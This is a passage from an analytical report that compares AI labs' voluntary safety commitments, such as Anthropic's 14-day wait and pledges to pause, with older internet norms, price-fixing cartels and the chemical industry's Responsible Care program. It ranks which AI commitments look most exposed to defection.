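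The waiting period is easier to judge, because Amodei gave an exact number. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the plan to a driver who slows from 90 km/h to 85 near a cliff in thick fog. Over six generations of models, waiting 14 days each time would add up to a delay of 84 days, and only if Anthropic's researchers could make no progress with older models while they waited. A rival gains very little by ignoring a wait that short and gives up little by copying it, so it is a low-stakes first test of whether labs will match one another's restraint on pace, as they did with their loss figures.

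## What kept the norms in force, and which signs came before defection

AI labs have been making safety commitments for little more than three years, too short a time to tell which will last. The four internet norms are decades old, and in each case the parties came to need one another less, or less equally. Comparing these norms with the AI commitments shows which conditions accompanied compliance and what changed before compliance failed.

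### The seven cases compared

| Case | What each party needed from the others | How fast others saw a breach | Who could punish, and at what cost | What changed the dependence | What replaced the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP congestion control | Restraint on shared links | Users never did; researchers took years | Network operators, who had to install equipment | Fair queuing, nearby servers, faster lines | Operators' equipment, for fair shares; most senders still slow down |
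| Robots.txt | Sites needed visitors; search engines needed pages | At once if the bot gave its name | Sites, by blocking, which could cost them readers | AI products that send few visitors | Blocking, licences and EU law, in part |
| Email anti-spam rules | Delivery to one another's users | As soon as anyone tested the server | Any operator, at the cost of some legitimate mail | Disposable accounts, then two dominant providers | Rules set by the largest providers |
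| Vulnerability disclosure | Finders needed a fix; vendors needed silence | At the deadline | Finders, by publishing, which exposed users | AI that finds flaws cheaply | Shorter deadlines; public reports of minor flaws |
| AI safety policies | Little, though rivals' restraint makes a pause less costly | Possibly months | Staff, customers and officials | Closer competition and more capable models | Conditional clauses |
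| Sharing AI safety findings | Others' jailbreaks and threat reports | Possibly never | Other members, by withholding their own findings | Some findings now help rivals build better models | Nothing so far |
| Joint AI slowdown | Rivals' willingness to wait | Weeks to months | Rivals, by resuming, which raises the danger for all | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

Mail operators in the late 1990s were in the strongest position to enforce their norms. They needed one another's networks, could test a suspect server themselves, and saved work by refusing its mail. AI labs that slow down together also need one another's restraint, but they can't quickly detect a breach or penalize a single offender.

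### Conditions that went with compliance

Parties complied most reliably where others could see a breach quickly. Anyone could test a mail server for open relaying, websites could read a crawler's name in their logs, and a fixed deadline made it clear when a software vendor was late. TCP was an exception. Users couldn't tell who was taking more than their share of bandwidth, but most senders complied because their software did so by default.

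Norms were also easier to sustain when someone could penalize the offender without hurting bystanders, as a mail operator does by refusing one server's messages. Vulnerability disclosure is evidence against this, because vendors met nearly all of Project Zero's deadlines even though the penalty for missing one also hurt their customers.

A penalty may work best when nobody has to use it. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international price-fixing cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Nearly all the cartels relied on a threat of retaliation, but only 19% are known to have retaliated, and the cartels that did were more likely to collapse from within. A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short, and these were less likely to collapse. Usually, members who had sold too much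 bought from those who had sold too little.

Punishment may result from trouble in a cartel rather than cause it, since cartels often punished members while they were quarrelling over the terms. The result still suggests that a group benefits from agreeing in advance on what happens to members who lose out. Publishers' licensing deals and bug bounties are loosely similar, because they pay people who no longer get enough from the original exchange.

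Norms lasted longer when people had little to gain by breaking them, as with open mail relays and pages that sites asked Google not to crawl. TCP is a counterexample, because users could have gotten a larger share of a busy link by opening extra connections, yet most never tried.

A norm can hold between unequal parties. The rule against open relays spread among roughly equal operators who could each block the others' mail. But Google followed robots.txt for millions of sites that it could easily have done without, and bulk senders follow Google's email rules although no single sender has any leverage over Google.

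In most of these cases, a few companies decided for everyone else by choosing the defaults in operating systems, mail software and search engines. The drawback is clear with robots.txt, where OpenAI could exempt its user-triggered bot by editing its own documentation. Small groups also had no advantage among the cartels Levenstein and Suslow studied. These had between 2 and 35 members, and small ones were as likely to collapse as large ones, although the basic model predicts that the number of members should matter.

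### Responsible Care: a promise without penalties

It is hard to tell how much any of the seven norms changed behaviour, because there is rarely a similar group of parties who made no promise to compare them with. The American chemical industry had such a group. In October 1989 its main trade association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental program. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

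All members of the association had to adopt the program, which contained more than 100 management practices. But one of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for failing.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business. Companies that joined were dirtier than comparable companies that did not, and improved more slowly afterwards.

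The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that joining did not make companies clean up faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but Lenox later attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

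Membership may even have protected careless companies, because outsiders found it harder to tell them from careful ones. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that a failure of self-regulation often hurts the whole industry. A company that shirks therefore keeps all of the savings but suffers only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

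There was no sign of this in the membership figures. The number of participating companies grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and King and Lenox found little difference between the companies that joined or left later and the existing members. Clean companies did not leave to protect their reputations. A voluntary program can therefore fail to change behaviour while its membership is stable or growing, so the number of AI companies that sign a pledge is not very reassuring.

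The date a company signs may be more informative. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) found that companies that joined an environmental agreement early were more likely to cooperate in substance, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. The scores on the White House pledges also fit this pattern, though membership of the Frontier Model Forum fits them better than signing date.

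King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's INPO, which was backed by a regulator that could shut down a plant. They suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge each company and have no stake in the result. King adds in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programs have impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a security program with third-party verification, according to a defender of Responsible Care quoted in the Duke Chronicle.

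Outsiders can reward compliance as well as punish breaches. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) studied the US government's 33/50 program, in which companies volunteered to cut pollution. It found evidence that participants received lighter regulatory scrutiny in return. A similar reward for AI companies would be risky unless somebody first checked that they had kept their promises.

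### Four outcomes when the dependence faded

Part of the TCP norm became unnecessary where operators divide a link's capacity among customers, because a compliant user there no longer needs other users to hold back to get a fair share. The earlier custom of relaying strangers' email had also become pointless before spammers made it harmful.

In email, the strongest parties, Google and Microsoft, took control of the norm and now set the terms on which other operators can reach their users. Cloudflare is moving into a similar position between websites and crawlers. When this happens, the rules can stay effective and may even become stricter, but the other parties lose their say in them.

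Technical barriers and law have partly replaced robots.txt. Sites that stopped trusting crawlers to obey the file put up firewalls, and European law now gives some of the file's instructions legal force. China's reporting rule also replaced part of the private bargain over vulnerability disclosure, but with one that serves the state.

Robots.txt is the only one of these norms that has partly broken down with visible harm, when bots knocked some online collections offline. Even there, the largest companies' training and search crawlers mostly followed it.

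The milder outcomes depended on the injured party being able to defend itself without the offender's consent. A network operator can install fair queuing, a mail operator can filter messages and a website can block a bot. Neither rival labs nor the public can install anything that protects them from a lab's careless training run, which leaves law as the main possible replacement for such a defence.

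Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause fits none of the four outcomes. The company withdrew it before any model had required a choice between pausing and breaking the pledge.

### The record of seven warning signs

Every possible warning sign except reduced disclosure has come before a breach or a withdrawal in at least one case. Each sign has also appeared at least once without either one following.

| Sign | What followed | How long before | False alarm |
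|---|---|---|---|
| Falling need for the other side | OpenAI's user-triggered bot stopped obeying robots.txt | 15 to 28 months | TCP, where the need fell and no crisis followed |
| Newcomers with no stake | The vitamin B6 cartel ended | Up to three years | Audio and video software that ignored congestion in the 1990s |
| Exceptions and conditional wording | Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause | 11 months | Project Zero's 14-day grace period |
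| Reduced disclosure | No clear case | Unknown | INPO's confidential inspection reports |
| Injured parties turning to barriers or law | OpenAI announced its exception to robots.txt | At most five months | Hewlett-Packard's legal threat against researchers in 2002 |
| Breaches that go unpunished | OpenAI announced the same exception | About a year | Cartels that tolerated a little cheating |
| A nearer finish line | Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause | Two weeks | The 33/50 program |

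The range for OpenAI's bot starts in August 2023, when the company was already collecting training data from sites without sending them visitors in return. The user-triggered bot obeyed robots.txt in a test in November 2024, but by the end of 2025 it was often reaching sites that had blocked it. By then OpenAI needed fresh pages more than ever, but it needed the sites' consent less, because robots.txt could not keep the bot out and many sites did not block it by other means. The useful measure is therefore how much the other side can still withhold, which may fall even while demand for what it offers is rising.

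TCP users came to depend less on one another's restraint because operators had added a protection that replaced it. A decline in mutual dependence is more worrying where no such protection exists. The outcome is still unclear for AI companies that hunt for software flaws. They need little from small projects, but Anthropic, at least, has so far treated those projects leniently.

Newcomers did the most damage when they competed directly for what the members were protecting. Levenstein and Suslow report that Chinese producers' share of the vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and that the cartel gave up by the first half of 1994. The audio and video programs of the 1990s threatened other internet users less while most people had slow modems.

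An exception to a commitment is more dangerous when it has no end date and the party that benefits decides whether it applies. Project Zero's grace period loosened a rule, but it had a fixed length and a clear condition, and vendors kept meeting the deadlines and got faster. Anthropic dropped a smaller commitment in March 2025, 11 months before it gave up the pledge to pause, but wording can also change too late to serve as a warning. Judging by TollBit's figures, that happened when OpenAI rewrote its page about robots.txt.

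*Join In... and Drop Out?*, a study of which companies leave the climate disclosure program CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), finds that transparency and effort both help keep a company in the program. This gives some support to treating secrecy as a warning sign, but secrecy doesn't always mean that a party is about to leave. INPO also kept its inspection reports confidential, and Anthropic may have redacted METR's evidence for the reason it gave.

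Barriers and lawsuits are the hardest sign of coming defection to interpret, because they can also revive a rule. Mail operators turned to blocklists in 1997, and over the next five years open relays almost disappeared. For robots.txt, Cloudflare began asking new customers about blocking AI crawlers in July 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its exception. Those prompts were partly a response to crawlers that already ignored the file, so they were mostly evidence of an existing problem.

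By TollBit's count, the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose about ninefold in a year, and most of the operators suffered no obvious penalty. Such a steep rise is a better warning of defection than a single breach, because agreements can survive some cheating. Levenstein and Suslow found cartels where some cheating went on throughout, and they attributed only six of the 81 break-ups mainly to cheating. At Responsible Care, the absence of expulsions did not lead companies to quit, since the program demanded so little that they had little reason to leave. There, the absence of expulsions was a sign of empty compliance rather than exit.

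A party close to failure has less reason to protect the future. Cartels were more likely to collapse when one member could not cover its interest payments out of its income. Evidence that impatience in general breaks up cartels is mixed. In the international sample, market interest rates made no difference. But Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) found that more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 broke up more often when real interest rates were high.

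A voluntary program can have lasting effects even when its end date is known in advance. According to McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, the 33/50 program led to increases in some pollution controls that lasted after it ended. Companies that have already paid for equipment or changed a routine may find it cheaper to continue. However, the lasting increase was in measures that deal with pollution after a plant has produced it, and the program may have drawn attention away from prevention.

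Progress toward a threshold has come before an AI lab's withdrawal only once, and it gave almost no warning. Anthropic said that a research threshold was getting harder to rule out, and only two weeks later it replaced its pledge. In November, Anthropic met a higher threshold, but this time it delayed training its next model.

Of the seven signs, falling need and a steady rise in unpunished breaches have the best record of predicting defection. Both appeared at least a year before it. Both also gave false alarms, plausibly because TCP users had another source of protection and the cartels' cheating stayed small.

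### How exposed the AI commitments look

The ranking below orders the commitments from most to least exposed to defection. It is a judgment based on the warning signs already present and on what would sustain each commitment if competitors stopped cooperating.

| Commitment | Warning signs | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common limits on capability, or joint pauses | Finish line close, developers outside the agreement, a lawsuit | Fear of a catastrophe |
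| 2. Anthropic's conditional duty to delay | Conditional wording, redacted evidence, an earlier pledge withdrawn | Reputation with staff and officials |
| 3. Sharing findings on dangerous capabilities, and testing rivals' models | Findings gaining commercial value, no published second round of tests | The Forum's agreement |
| 4. OpenAI's safeguard requirements | An exception for careless rivals, a rewrite under way | OpenAI must announce any use of the exception |
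| 5. Anthropic's 14-day wait | Adopted as an experiment | Low cost, evaluators inside the company |
| 6. Access for outside evaluators | Redactions, a dispute over OpenAI's dismissals | Companies need credible assessments; government deadlines for audits |
| 7. Sharing jailbreaks and threats | Some developers outside the Forum | Each company gains, and sharing costs little |

Common limits come first, although no lab has adopted them yet, because they require the largest sacrifice and nobody can verify or enforce them. They have also led to a lawsuit, in which four consumers alleged in September 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and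 Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

Websites and mail operators put up barriers or went to court because somebody had broken a norm, whereas the consumers in this case object to the norm itself. Even if they lose, the suit gives labs another reason not to bind themselves to a joint limit.

Anthropic's duty to delay ranks almost as high because the company decides when the duty applies, and it probably didn't apply when Anthropic crossed its own research threshold. Amodei also writes that Anthropic believes it is possible to build AI safely and would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise doesn't depend on competitors, but only Anthropic can know whether its belief has changed, so outsiders couldn't tell if it broke the promise.

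The 14-day wait is less exposed mainly because it is so short. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed a law that would initially require every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait on its own, and the gap roughly indicates how much of its restraint depends on competitors being bound too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could grow over time. If it grows while rivals do nothing, the commitment rests on something firmer than reciprocity, but Anthropic will also be more tempted to drop it.

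There is some evidence of effort behind Anthropic's promises. The company said it would move more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety projects, and would extend its six-week training delay if the work was not finished by January, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). Moving staff takes more effort than publishing an essay, and effort of this kind helped keep companies in CDP. But Anthropic could move the staff back within weeks, whereas a factory that has installed pollution controls has little reason to remove them.

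OpenAI's safeguard requirements could move up or down the list when the company finishes rewriting its framework. It would be a bad sign if the new version still let OpenAI relax a rule in response to careless rivals but no longer required it to announce that it had done so, because outsiders would lose their best chance of noticing.

Sharing jailbreaks is the commitment most likely to hold because, like closing an open relay, it takes little effort and keeps a useful relationship going. Its weakness is that members could share less and less for a long time before others noticed.

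### Limits of the comparison

Seven cases are too few to show which conditions make a norm last, and they are not independent. Google appears in all four internet cases, and OpenAI and Anthropic appear in five of the seven. One company's change of strategy could therefore affect several norms at once and make the same sign seem to have predicted defection several times.

The cases also attract attention because something went wrong. Many technical standards and industry promises work quietly for decades, and some have probably survived losing members, adding exceptions or tolerating breaches. Price-fixing research has a related problem. The cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's international sample lasted a median of seven years, but all of them had been caught, and very short-lived cartels probably escaped notice. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), an earlier survey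 of cartel studies, concluded that many cartels survive and that theory alone can't settle whether a given one will.

To estimate how likely a commitment is to fail after a warning sign appears, we need to know how often voluntary commitments fail in general. Suppose that a sign appears before 80% of failures but also appears in 40% of the commitments that hold. If one commitment in ten fails, the chance of failure after the sign appears is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.36), or 18%, so the sign is usually a false alarm. If half of them fail, the chance of failure after the same sign is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 67%.

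The warning times are also uncertain, because someone who already knows when a breach occurred can choose an earlier event to count from. The warning time for Anthropic's pledge would be 16 months instead of 11 if the count began in October 2024, when the company lengthened the time between full evaluations. A fairer test would list every safety commitment that frontier developers now have in force, record any warning signs each year, and count how many commitments lapse with and without those signs.
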